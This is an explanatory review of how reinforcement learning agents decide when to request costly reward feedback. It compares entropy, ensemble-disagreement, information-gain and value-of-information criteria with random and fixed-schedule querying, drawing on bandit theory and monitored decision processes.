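# When a Learning Agent Should Ask for a Reward: Entropy, Ensemble and Reward-Uncertainty Criteria Compared with Random and Constant Querying

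## What it means for a learning agent to ask for its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In a video game the reward is easy to get because the game already keeps a score. In many other tasks, a person has to watch and give marks, a simulation has to run for hours, or a stronger AI model has to grade an answer. Satici and Roberts (2025), in *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, give the example of planning against a disease outbreak. Taking an action in the simulator and seeing the next state is quick, but judging how good the action was means following its effects across many places, possibly over a long time.

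A learning agent that must ask for its reward can usually act far more often than it can get feedback. Each request for feedback is a query. The query criterion is the rule that decides whether to make a query or what to ask about, and the query budget is the number or share of queries the agent may make. Researchers have tried criteria based on how undecided the agent is, how far several models of the reward disagree, and how uncertain a single predicted reward is. All of these make training more complicated, and whether they are worth using depends on how they compare with much simpler rules, such as asking at random, every fourth step or every time.

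### A robot, a cup and a person who gives marks

Suppose a robot is learning to carry a cup from a kitchen table to a shelf while a person watches. At each step, the robot's state includes its position, the cup's position and whether its gripper is closed. The robot picks one of four actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, or open or close the gripper. The person then gives it a reward: −1 for bumping into a chair, 10 for leaving the cup on the shelf, and 0 for anything else. The robot chooses actions according to its policy, which gives each action a probability in each state.

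The robot is trying to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from now until the attempt ends, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and marks of 0, −1, 0 and 10, the return is −0.9 + 7.29 = 6.39. A route that avoided the chair but took two more steps would return 5.90, so bumping into the chair is the better choice under these marks.

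Marking every step soon becomes too much work for one person. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, notes that even simple Atari games took thousands of queries to learn from human preferences. The usual remedy is a reward model, a learned function that predicts the mark for a given state and action from the marks collected so far. In Satici and Roberts's algorithm, the agent stores every step it takes and uses the reward model's prediction for any step without a mark. A query therefore supplies the true reward for one step and also corrects the model that predicts the rest. Because the agent trains on predicted marks exactly as it would on real ones, errors in the model affect what it learns.

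An agent can ask for a comparison instead of a number. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) have people say which of two short recordings of behaviour they prefer. This is easier than giving a precise score, and a reward model can learn from those answers too.

In principle, an agent should ask for its reward when the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in return from acting on the answer, exceeds the penalty for asking. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must accept such a penalty each time they see a reward. They found the value of information intractable to compute even in very simple problems. Most practical criteria instead use a measure of uncertainty, which is easier to compute but only loosely related to that value.

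### Whether to ask now, and which items to ask about

An agent that asks for rewards while it acts decides at every step whether to ask. It computes a score for the current state and queries if the score crosses a threshold. Satici and Roberts convert their score into a confidence between 0 and 1, and their agent requests the reward whenever confidence is 0.25 or lower.

An agent can also first collect a pool of recorded steps or candidate questions, rank them by score, and ask the person about the highest-ranked ones until the budget runs out. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar method on a small scale. After each episode (one attempt at the task), the agent asks people only about the state-action pairs it is most uncertain about.

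With a threshold, the agent asks less and eventually stops if its uncertainty falls as it learns. This is attractive, but a score on the wrong scale makes the agent ask constantly or never. A ranking fixes the number of queries in advance and uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter. However, it always selects that number of queries, even from a pool in which none is worth asking.

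Both procedures come from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a classifier chooses the examples that people should label for it. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) calls them stream-based and pool-based, and traces the most common criterion, asking about the example whose predicted label is least certain, to work by Lewis and Gale in 1994. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) gives a simple case in which choosing provably helps. A learner has to find the boundary between two classes on a line of length 1. If it picks its own points, it can halve the remaining interval with each question and find the boundary to within a thousandth in ten questions, whereas it would need thousands of random points. The problem is harder in one respect in reinforcement learning, because an agent generates its experiences with its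 own policy and every answer may change that policy, while a classifier's pool usually stays the same.

### Policy entropy

The cheapest score needs nothing beyond the policy. Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions a available in a state s:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. If the robot gives each of its four actions a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible. If one action has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Dividing the entropy by its maximum gives a score between 0 and 1, so one threshold can work for tasks with different numbers of actions.

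Some agents have no action probabilities and instead estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the return they expect after taking it. Satici and Roberts convert these Q-values to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each Q-value and divides by the total. The entropy then depends on the scale of the reward. Q-values of 1 and 2 give 0.84 bits. If the person multiplies every reward by ten, the Q-values become 10 and 20 and the entropy drops below 0.001 bits, although the agent has learned nothing new.

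A more basic difficulty is that policy entropy measures how undecided the robot is about what to do, not how uncertain it is about the reward. If the robot can pass the chair equally well on the left and on the right, a fully trained policy may stay split between the two, and the robot will keep asking about rewards it already knows. A robot that settled early on a mediocre route has low entropy, so it stops asking in the states where a reward might have corrected it.

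### Uncertainty about the reward

Other criteria are based on the reward model. In one design, the model outputs a mean and a variance for each step, which describe a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over the possible marks. The agent can use the variance σ² directly as the score, or it can use reward entropy, which for a Gaussian is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits and therefore ranks steps in the same order. Unlike the entropy of a choice among four actions, this entropy can be negative. A standard deviation of 1 gives about 2.0 bits, and 0.1 gives about −1.3. Satici and Roberts clip the values to the range from 0 to 10 and rescale them before applying a threshold.

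Another design trains several reward models for the same task and scores each item by the spread of their predictions, the ensemble disagreement. The members differ because each starts from its own random weights, and in some versions because each also trains on its own random sample of the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for the reward models behind chatbots, gives the usual formula. If K members predict r₁, r₂ and so on for one item, the reward estimate is their mean r̄ and the uncertainty is their standard deviation u:

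u² = (1/(K−1)) Σₖ (rₖ − r̄)²

If three ensemble members predict marks of 2, 5 and 8, their predictions have a mean of 5, a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. If all three predict 5, the standard deviation is 0. For questions with two possible answers, Shin and colleagues measure disagreement as p(1−p), where p is the fraction of members that predict one of the answers. Disagreement peaks at 0.25, when the members are evenly split.

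The variance that a single model predicts and the variance across an ensemble are easy to confuse, but they respond to different kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the two kinds with the questions of how a tossed coin will land and what the Swahili word *kichwa* means. Both have "head" and "tail" as possible answers, and someone who speaks no Swahili might give the two answers equal odds in both cases. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from a lack of data, which a dictionary would supply. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from chance in the outcome, and nothing one could look up would remove it.

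In the kitchen, the person may give the same step a mark of 4 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday. A reward model that outputs a mean and a variance can learn that spread from the marks, and *RewardUQ* treats such models as capturing aleatoric uncertainty. Ensemble members that have all been trained on plenty of marks for the step should converge on a prediction of 5, even if the person's marks keep varying. If each member outputs a mean and a variance, the total variance equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. More queries can shrink the variance of the means.

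The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes which overlap heavily on one measurement can separate cleanly once the learner has a second. The robot's marks may vary because the cup is sometimes full and the camera cannot see inside it. That variation is noise for this robot, but a better camera would make it learnable.

### Information gain, and a coin-flip question beside an unlearned one

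*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the main idea of active learning as bringing down epistemic uncertainty quickly. Information gain turns that aim into a formula. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the reward model, D for the answers so far, x for a candidate question and y for its answer. The gain is the expected fall in the entropy of θ once the answer arrives:

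gain(x) = H[θ | D] − (average over y of H[θ | D, x, y])

To compute it this way, the agent would have to update its model separately for every candidate question and every possible answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this with an identity that moves the calculation from the parameters to the answers:

gain(x) = H[y | x, D] − (average over θ of H[y | x, θ])

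The criterion is called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. With an ensemble, each member represents one possible setting of θ. The agent averages the members' predictions, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average of the members' own entropies.

The robot could ask the person whether the cup's handle should point left or right, or whether the cup should stand upright or upside down. The person has no preference about the handle and answers that question on a whim. They care a good deal about whether the cup is upright, but the robot has never asked. An ensemble of two predictors estimates the probability that the person will pick the first option in each question. Both predictors have been trained on many whimsical answers to the handle question, and both estimate 0.5. On the upright question, one estimates 0.1 and the other 0.9, because they started from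 different random weights and have not yet been trained on data that would bring their estimates closer.

The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases. The entropy of a two-way answer with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

and h(0.5) is 1 bit, the maximum. An entropy criterion therefore gives the two questions the same top score. No cleverer function of the average would do better, since the averages are identical.

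The second term of the information gain separates the two questions. A prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, so the handle question has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0. A prediction of 0.1 or 0.9 has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the upright question has a gain of about 0.53 bits. The first form of the formula gives the same figure. Before the answer, the robot considers the two predictors equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the person picks "upright", Bayes' rule moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the predictor that gave that answer a probability of 0.9, and about 0.47 bits remain. On the handle question, both predictors give the answer the same probability, so the odds stay even.

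Two more pairs with the same average bring out how the other scores behave. The entropies and gains are in bits.

| Predictions | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Information gain | Variance | Vote disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

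Counting votes treats predictions of 0.45 and 0.55 as total disagreement, though the two predictors hardly differ. Houlsby and colleagues criticise committee votes for discarding each member's confidence in this way. Variance puts the four pairs in the same order as information gain. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the choice between variance and entropy-based measures follows from how wrong predictions are penalised. A squared-error penalty leads to variance, and a logarithmic penalty on stated probabilities leads to entropy.

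Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial data set with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, and both the entropy criterion and committee voting did poorly on it. Without noise, the entropy criterion and BALD are equivalent, and on many of the real data sets in the study the two performed equally well. The entropy criterion's weakness should therefore matter most where the feedback is noisy. A deterministic simulator whose full state the agent can see gives no random answers, but a tired person, or a crowd whose members want different things, gives many. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) uses the field's nickname for this failure, the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent fixates on uncertainty that it cannot resolve. In that paper's experiments, however, the choice of criterion made little difference, and even random selection worked.

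Information gain can also be misleading. Two predictors that were never trained on a given type of question may both output 0.5 by default. Because they agree, the formula treats the answer as random, like a coin flip, even though the predictors just haven't learned it. More generally, Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that information gain is only the current model's estimate of how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be badly wrong.

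A single network can fail in the opposite way, by giving confident outputs where it has no training data. Cohn and colleagues illustrated this with a network learning a shape made of two separate regions, one of which the initial random sample had missed. The learner queried only points where the network's output lay between 0.1 and 0.9. After ten rounds, it had concentrated its queries on the region already sampled and made none in the other.

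Some information is also of little use. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that BALD can be poorly suited to prediction, because uncertainty about a model's parameters need not match uncertainty about the predictions needed. For example, the robot could gain many bits of information about marks in kitchen corners that no sensible route passes through.

### What a criterion has to beat

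With random querying, the agent chooses when or what to ask by chance. With constant querying, it asks on a fixed schedule. With full feedback, it receives every reward, which shows what the same learner achieves when feedback is not limited.

Satici and Roberts make their two simple baselines by changing only the score in their algorithm. For random querying, they replace the entropy with a random number between 0 and 1, which produces a query on about a quarter of the steps when the confidence threshold is 0.25. For constant querying, they drop the entropy and keep only a term that lowers confidence the longer the agent goes without a reward. In the exponential version of this term, confidence starts at 1 after each query and falls to 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. The last value is below the threshold, so the agent asks on every fourth step.

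Random querying is a stronger baseline than it sounds because it covers situations in proportion to how often they occur, cannot get stuck on a noisy question, and needs no ensemble. Settles explains that uncertainty criteria tend to pick outliers. An item can lie exactly on the boundary between two classes and resemble nothing else in the data, so the model learns little about the rest from its label.

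A comparison of query rules is fair only if it accounts for how many queries each rule makes. One way is to plot performance against the number of queries and compare the curves at the same number. In an example from Settles, a classifier learning to tell baseball articles from hockey articles reaches an accuracy of 0.810 after 30 labels with uncertainty sampling and 0.730 with random sampling. The other way is to fix the performance and count the queries. Houlsby and colleagues counted how many more labels each rival method needed than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance available from the whole pool, and Satici and Roberts count the rewards an agent uses before it converges. Accounting for queries matters most with threshold rules, because the number they make isn't fixed in advance. When a rule ranks the candidates instead, it is easy to give both methods the same number of queries,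 as *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) does in testing active selection for training language models on preferences.

The active and random agents also need the same learner, with the same network, settings and number of training updates. The average of several models often predicts better than any one of them, so if the active agent has an ensemble and the random agent has a single reward model, a gain from averaging may look like a gain from the query criterion. The random agent should therefore have the same ensemble but not use it to choose its queries.

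Luck also affects reinforcement learning results, which vary widely with the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of events in training. Satici and Roberts ran 25 seeds in two of their tasks and only five in the third. In one of the tasks with 25 seeds, a single bad run pulled down the average curve of one of their best methods.

The last condition concerns what to measure. The final return matters because the goal is a good policy, but it can be high even when the reward model is worthless. Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in standard datasets of recorded behaviour with zero or another constant, then trained agents on them. On many of these benchmarks, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true rewards, or better. Such benchmarks cannot be used to tell a good query criterion from a bad one, because the rewards hardly affect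 the outcome.

The reward model therefore also needs to be tested directly. *RewardUQ* measures how often the model scores the preferred answer higher in held-out comparisons, and how closely its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, which is called calibration. These measures can also make a model look better than it is. A reward model could be right about 95% of the steps in the kitchen but wrong about the moment when the cup touches the shelf, and a robot trained on it might learn to hover there without ever letting go.

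## Paying to see rewards in bandits and small decision problems

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two treatments. Giving a treatment costs little, but paying doctors to judge the result adds £5,000 per patient. After 200 trials, the two treatments look almost equally good. A patient benefits from a good treatment whether or not a doctor evaluates the result, so the evaluation is worth buying only if it could improve later choices enough to justify its cost.

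Krueger and colleagues set out this problem at a 2016 workshop. At each step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a query cost c to see the reward. The reward counts towards the agent's total even if the agent doesn't see it. They studied problems small enough for an agent to estimate the value of information directly, without relying on a measure of uncertainty.

### The cost of telling two arms apart

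The simplest case is a bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, called arms. Each arm pays a random reward whose mean is fixed but unknown. Over n rounds, the agent's regret is what it loses compared with always pulling the best arm and never paying for a query:

Regret = E[ Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + c·Qₜ) ]

Here μ* is the mean reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent queries in that round and 0 otherwise. E is the expectation over all randomness.

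Worst-case regret over n rounds grows as n^(1/2) when rewards are free to see and as n^(2/3) when there is a query cost. The difference comes from pairs of arms whose means are very close. If the means differ by a gap Δ, it takes roughly 1/Δ² observations to tell which arm is better. In an ordinary bandit, each observation adds at most Δ to the regret, because the only loss comes from pulling the worse arm, so the whole comparison adds about 1/Δ. An agent that skips the comparison and commits to the wrong arm has regret nΔ. The hardest case is when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = n^(−1/2), which gives regret of n^(1/2).

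In the paid version, each observation costs c, however close the arms are. Telling apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ therefore costs about c/Δ², while playing the worse arm for all n rounds loses nΔ. The two are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret is then c^(1/3)·n^(2/3). With 10,000 rounds and a cost of 1, ignoring constant factors, the regret is about 460, compared with 100 when observations are free.

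Krueger and colleagues took the exponent from earlier theory on learning with incomplete feedback. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved that no algorithm can improve on a worst-case regret of c^(1/3)·n^(2/3). Making feedback eight times cheaper therefore only halves this regret. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, studied an earlier, related bandit in which the agent can buy the rewards of any number of arms in each round.

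### Why the usual exploration rules never ask

Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore through optimism. They add a bonus to the estimated reward of any action they have rarely tried, then act as if the inflated estimates were true. Another popular method, Thompson sampling, draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for that world. Both work well when the agent automatically sees the reward of every action it takes.

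With a query cost c, every arm comes in two versions, "pull" and "pull and query". The second is worse by c in every possible world, so an agent that treats either its optimistic estimates or its sampled world as true has no reason to query. Schulze and Evans point out that ordinary Q-learning fails too, even if it sometimes queries at random. It learns that each action is worth less with a query than without one, and therefore learns not to query.

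The obvious fix, querying only when one more observation would improve the agent's choice by more than c, makes the agent stop too early. Suppose the agent has seen eight rewards, each either 0 or 1, from each of two arms. Arm A returned 1 six times and arm B four times. Starting from a uniform prior, the agent estimates their means as 0.7 and 0.5. One more success would raise B's estimate to 0.55, and one more failure would lower A's to 0.64. Neither changes which arm looks better, so a single query has a value of exactly zero. Yet there is about a one-in-six chance that B is better, and the agent may have thousands of rounds left in which it could benefit from knowing that.

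### Query first, then stop for good

In a bandit, the best plan is to query for a while and then never again. If the agent doesn't query in one round, it knows no more in the next and has fewer rounds left in which to use an answer, so a query that wasn't worth making in the first round won't be worth making in the second.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Price of Knowledge*. For any agent, such as one that queries every fourth round or at random, there is another that makes the same queries in an unbroken run at the start and has no higher expected regret. The queries can be moved because the arms do not change and the agent learns nothing in rounds without a query. After its last query, the second agent picks one arm at random from those that the original agent would have pulled without querying, and pulls it in every remaining round. In a bandit of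 known length, spreading queries out over time therefore has no advantage, and the only decisions left are which arms to query and when to stop.

The argument fails if the situation changes from round to round, because some situations are more informative than others. Tucker and colleagues tested this case on records from the Yahoo front page, where the agent picks a news article for each visitor. Their adaptive rule queries when the answer would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than c. It did as well as a regression model trained on all the data with no query cost. A rule that queried for a preset number of rounds at the start did worse because it queried more often than it needed to. But they set that number from a cautious worst-case formula, so the rule might have done better with a well-tuned number.

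### The mind-changing cost heuristic

The mind-changing cost heuristic, which Krueger and colleagues proposed for bandits, avoids the short-sightedness of the one-query calculation. It considers the whole run of queries that might change the agent's mind. The agent queries if

c·m < α·L

where m is the estimated number of queries in a row needed to bring the second-best arm level with the best, L is the expected regret from committing to the current best arm for all remaining rounds, and α is a constant to tune. For two arms, the estimate is

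m = 2·((T + 1)·Δ̂)²

rounded up, where T is the number of times the agent has observed the second-best arm and Δ̂ is the gap between the two estimated means. The more often the agent has seen an arm, the less each new reward moves its estimate, so m grows with T.

In the example above, T is 8 and Δ̂ is 0.2, so m is 2 × 1.8² = 6.48, or 7 after rounding up. To calculate L, the agent averages the loss from committing to A over the true means that its observations allow. The loss is the difference between the two means when B is better and zero otherwise, and it averages about 0.019 per round. With 1,000 rounds left, L is 19. Seven queries at a cost of 2 each come to 14, so with α = 1 the agent keeps querying. With 500 rounds left, L is 9.5, and the agent commits to A for good. If each query costs 50, the seven queries cost 350, and the agent would need more than 18,000 remaining rounds to justify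 them.

Krueger and colleagues compared the heuristic with several rivals over 10,000 rounds, at query costs of 2 and 50. One rival queried in round t with probability 1/t, or about ten times in total. Another stopped querying once its bandit algorithm had settled on a single arm. Both rules ignore the query cost, and each sometimes did badly as a result. The heuristic never quite came first, but it performed more reliably across the two costs. In a separate test with six arms, it had slightly lower regret than querying for a fixed number of rounds, and its results depended much less on tuning.

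Tucker and colleagues later found that, in two-armed tests, the heuristic committed to an arm earlier than their own rules and was much more likely to commit to the wrong one. That mistake does little harm when the arms have similar rewards or few rounds remain, and the heuristic performed better in those conditions. Their adaptive rule did better with larger gaps between the arms and longer runs.

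None of these rules accounts for arms that cost different amounts to observe. Schur and colleagues designed an algorithm that does, for problems in which similar arms have similar rewards. It can infer the value of an expensive arm by querying cheaper, similar arms. In their simulations, its regret hardly changed as the price of the most expensive arm rose, while the regret of Tucker and colleagues' rules increased. Those rules were at a disadvantage because they had to treat every arm as if it had the highest price.

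### Rewards that are uncertain but not worth knowing

With more than one state, the agent also has to decide where to query. Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of information for each state s and action a by comparing two agents. One knows the reward R(s,a) and the other has only its current beliefs. Each follows the policy that looks best given what it knows, and the value of information is the average difference in their returns per episode. The number of times to query that reward is then

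N(s,a) = k·E·VOI / c

where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the value of information and k sets how eager the agent is to query. E·VOI is the total improvement available, so dividing it by c gives the number of queries that the improvement could pay for. Suppose the kitchen robot would gain 0.05 per episode from knowing the mark for putting the cup on a certain shelf. If 1,000 episodes remain, a mark costs 10 and k is 1, the robot should ask about that shelf five times. With 200 episodes left, it should ask once.

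The long-Y environment shows how much the value of learning a reward can differ from the agent's uncertainty about it. The environment is a corridor that forks at the far end, so the agent walks through the same states in every episode and makes a single choice at the fork. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the agent's initial belief about the reward in each state is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the reward entropy is about 2.0 bits in every state. But learning that a state halfway down the corridor had a reward of −3 would have zero value, because the agent would still have to walk through it.

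If the agent knew the reward in one of the two states beyond the fork, it would go there when the reward was above 0 and to the other state when it was below. This would raise its average reward by about 0.4 per episode. With 4,096 episodes left, a query cost of 10 and no answers yet, the formula allows about 160 queries of that state and none in the corridor. A reward-entropy criterion would initially rank all the states equally. Random querying would make most of its queries in the corridor, where the agent spends most of its time. Methods for larger problems try to keep the formula's advantage by weighting uncertainty by its effect on the policy.

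When the agent must choose between branches matters as much as how uncertain the rewards are. Schulze and Evans use a similar environment, Late Fork, and a counterpart, Early Fork, in which the agent chooses a branch at the start. In Early Fork, every reward along both branches is relevant to that choice, so the agent should query all of them.

Krueger and colleagues compared their formula with two simple baselines. One queried each state-action pair up to 25 times, and the other made the same total number of queries without a limit per pair. They had tuned the limit of 25 by hand on earlier experiments, which wouldn't usually be possible in practice. They also tried choosing a single number of queries for all pairs by simulating how well different numbers would work.

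The formula did better in long-Y, as expected. The simulation method did better in a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end. Results were similar in a small grid, where the formula led to higher returns but made too many queries to justify their cost. Never querying did remarkably well in the chain when queries were expensive. Krueger and colleagues did not regard these tests as a rigorous evaluation. One problem was that they estimated the value of information from just one sampled environment at a time. A reward that is worth knowing on average will often look worthless in a single sample, so the agent queried too little in the early episodes, when answers are most useful.

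### Planning queries by tree search

The formula values each reward on its own and ignores queries the agent might make later. Schulze and Evans instead let the agent plan whole sequences of queries. Their algorithm draws a possible environment from the agent's beliefs, simulates acting in it with and without queries, and repeats this many thousands of times to build a search tree. Acting without a query leaves the agent's beliefs about rewards unchanged, while a query leads to a separate branch for each reward it might reveal. With unlimited simulations, the method converges on the best possible plan.

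An existing tree-search algorithm rarely queried in practice. To save time, such algorithms finish each simulation with a simple policy instead of extending the tree. That policy learned only from real queries, so it could not exploit anything the agent discovered in simulation. Queries therefore looked useless, so the agent made none and the policy never improved. Schulze and Evans fixed this by letting the simple policy learn from simulated rewards as well. They also averaged several simulations before deciding which branches to explore.

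The algorithms were tested on a two-armed bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a query cost of 0.5 and up to 40 rounds. The new algorithm's return came close to that of an agent that knew the better arm but still made three queries. The old algorithm did little better than choosing at random.

Schulze and Evans then compared their algorithm with the mind-changing heuristic and with First-N, which queries each state-action pair the first N times it comes up. They tuned N on random problems and kept it fixed, but had to tune the heuristic separately for each type of problem to get reasonable results. The table gives average total returns after query costs.

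| Problem | Tree search | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork (size 4), 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late Fork (size 4), 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early Fork (size 5), 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork (size 5), 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

Tree search did best on the random problems without making more queries than First-N. With 50 episodes, First-N did best in both fork environments. The agent had longer to recover the cost of unnecessary queries, while the search tree was much larger but the number of simulations had not increased. The problems also suited First-N because all the rewards were 0 or 1 and one value of N worked reasonably well everywhere. If some rewards had been far noisier than others, a fixed N would have been too high for some and too low for the rest.

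### Questions chosen for gain or for policy uncertainty

In earlier work on robots that can ask a human operator for help, *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Robert Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) has the agent estimate how much each possible question would improve its return from its current state onwards. For each possible answer, the agent works out its new policy and compares it with the old one, judging both by its updated beliefs. It uses the updated beliefs for both because an answer can lower the expected return and still help the agent choose, as when it learns that a shelf is worth less than expected. The agent averages the gain over the possible answers and asks the best question only if its gain exceeds its cost.

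This calculation is optimal if the agent can ask just one question and will learn nothing else afterwards. In a grid of nine states, one question about a reward improved the return by 1.23 on average when the agent chose it this way, and by 0.85 when it chose at random. The best single question in hindsight would have given 1.34. In a smaller problem shaped like a tree, the choice made little difference, with gains of 0.058 for the calculated question and 0.053 for a random one. The advantage in the grid also shrank when the agent was given two extra answers to random questions, after which the totals were 2.27 and 1.97.

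Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, compared expected gain with active sampling, a criterion based on uncertainty about the policy. The agent asks what the operator would do in some state, and the answer reveals something about the rewards the operator has in mind. Active sampling picks the state where the agent is least sure which action is best, averaging over the reward functions it still considers possible. Unlike the policy entropy of a trained agent, this measure depends on uncertainty about the reward, but it ignores how likely the agent is to reach the state and how much reward a wrong action there would lose.

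One test used a grid of 441 squares with two regions that could each be good or bad. When the discount factor was 0.2, so that only the next few rewards mattered, expected gain did much better than active sampling, which was no better than asking at random. At 0.9, expected gain was still ahead after two to four questions. At 0.99 the difference shrank, and active sampling was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions. At 0.999, expected gain led again. Cohn, Durfee and Singh examined the questions and found that expected gain concentrated on squares near the start when the discount factor was low, and on the area around the goal, where the agent would spend most of its time, when it was very high. Active sampling had no such preference, which helped only when neither area dominated.

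Expected gain is slow to compute because the agent has to work out a new policy for every possible answer. In a simulated driving task, active sampling evaluated each question about 200 times faster. When the agent had less than about three seconds to choose a question, active sampling found better ones because it could consider far more candidates. With more time, expected gain did better. A combined method, in which active sampling drew up a shortlist from 16 random questions and expected gain chose from it, matched or beat the other two at every time limit. In all these tests a program answered in place of the operator, so the results do not cover people who give inconsistent answers.

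### When a reward may be impossible to see

So far, the agent could always see a reward by paying for it. In practice, the person who gives rewards may have gone home, or the sensor may cover only part of the room. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) study such cases in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, using monitored Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states and costs and determines whether the agent sees each reward. Paying a fixed cost per query is a special case. The agent might instead have to press a button, find an expert or carry out several steps in the right order before it sees a reward.

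One of their examples is a corridor with a small coin at the left end, a large coin at the right end and a button that switches the monitor on at a cost. The agent starts near the left. An optimistic agent initially assumes that both coins are equally valuable and heads for the nearer one. Because the monitor is off, it never sees the small coin's reward, so it doesn't correct its estimate and keeps collecting the small coin forever.

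The agent proposed by Parisi and colleagues does not use rewards to decide when to explore. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's states, and takes the least-tried pair as its goal. If N is the count for that pair and t is the number of steps so far, the agent heads for the goal whenever log t / N is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. To reach the goal, it learns a separate value function from a signal that is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which it can always observe even when the monitor hides the reward.

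They tested this against five other exploration methods in four small environments, with rewards always visible and with five kinds of monitor, one of which charged 0.2 per query. Only their method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs in every combination. Even a monitor that hid non-zero rewards at random half the time misled the other methods. The scores come from test episodes in which the agent followed its best policy without exploring, so they leave out query charges during training. The method observed far more rewards than the others did, and it tries every pair about equally often, much as First-N does. It therefore shows how to ensure that an agent learns the rewards, but not how to do so with few queries.

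Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, added rewards that the agent can never see. No amount of exploration will reveal whether an action with such a reward is good or bad, so they aim for the policy that does best if every permanently hidden reward is as low as possible. But the agent cannot tell at first whether a reward is permanently hidden or just hard to see. If it assumes the worst too early, it will avoid actions whose rewards it could have learned, but if it stays optimistic, it will keep trying for ever to see rewards that are permanently hidden.

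In most episodes, their algorithm assumes the worst about any reward the agent has never seen. In the others, it favours actions that might still reveal such a reward. After n failed attempts to see a reward, its upper estimate of the chance of success is 1 − e^(−β/n), where β is a constant. With β = 3, this is 95% after one failure, about 10% after 30 and 1% after 300, so the agent gradually stops trying. In the experiments, the number of these exploratory episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

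The algorithm beat the 2024 method on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five. In one additional problem, some states had hidden rewards of −10, and the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time even when it was on. The new algorithm learned to avoid the hidden states, while the older one kept visiting them. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked cut the steps it needed by about 30%. Kazemipour and colleagues also proved a limit on how long the algorithm can keep making poor decisions, which is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. Both methods rely on counting visits to individual states, and extending them to problems with too many states to count remains future work.

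## Policy entropy and reward entropy as triggers in three control tasks

Counting visits to every state, or simulating the value of each answer, is impractical for an agent that steers a car or moves a robot arm. Satici and Roberts designed a rule for neural network agents that needs less computation. The agent computes its confidence from its policy entropy alone, or from its policy entropy and reward entropy together, and requests the reward when its confidence is 0.25 or lower. Other researchers use similar entropy thresholds to decide when an agent should request advice about its actions, but this agent requests only rewards.

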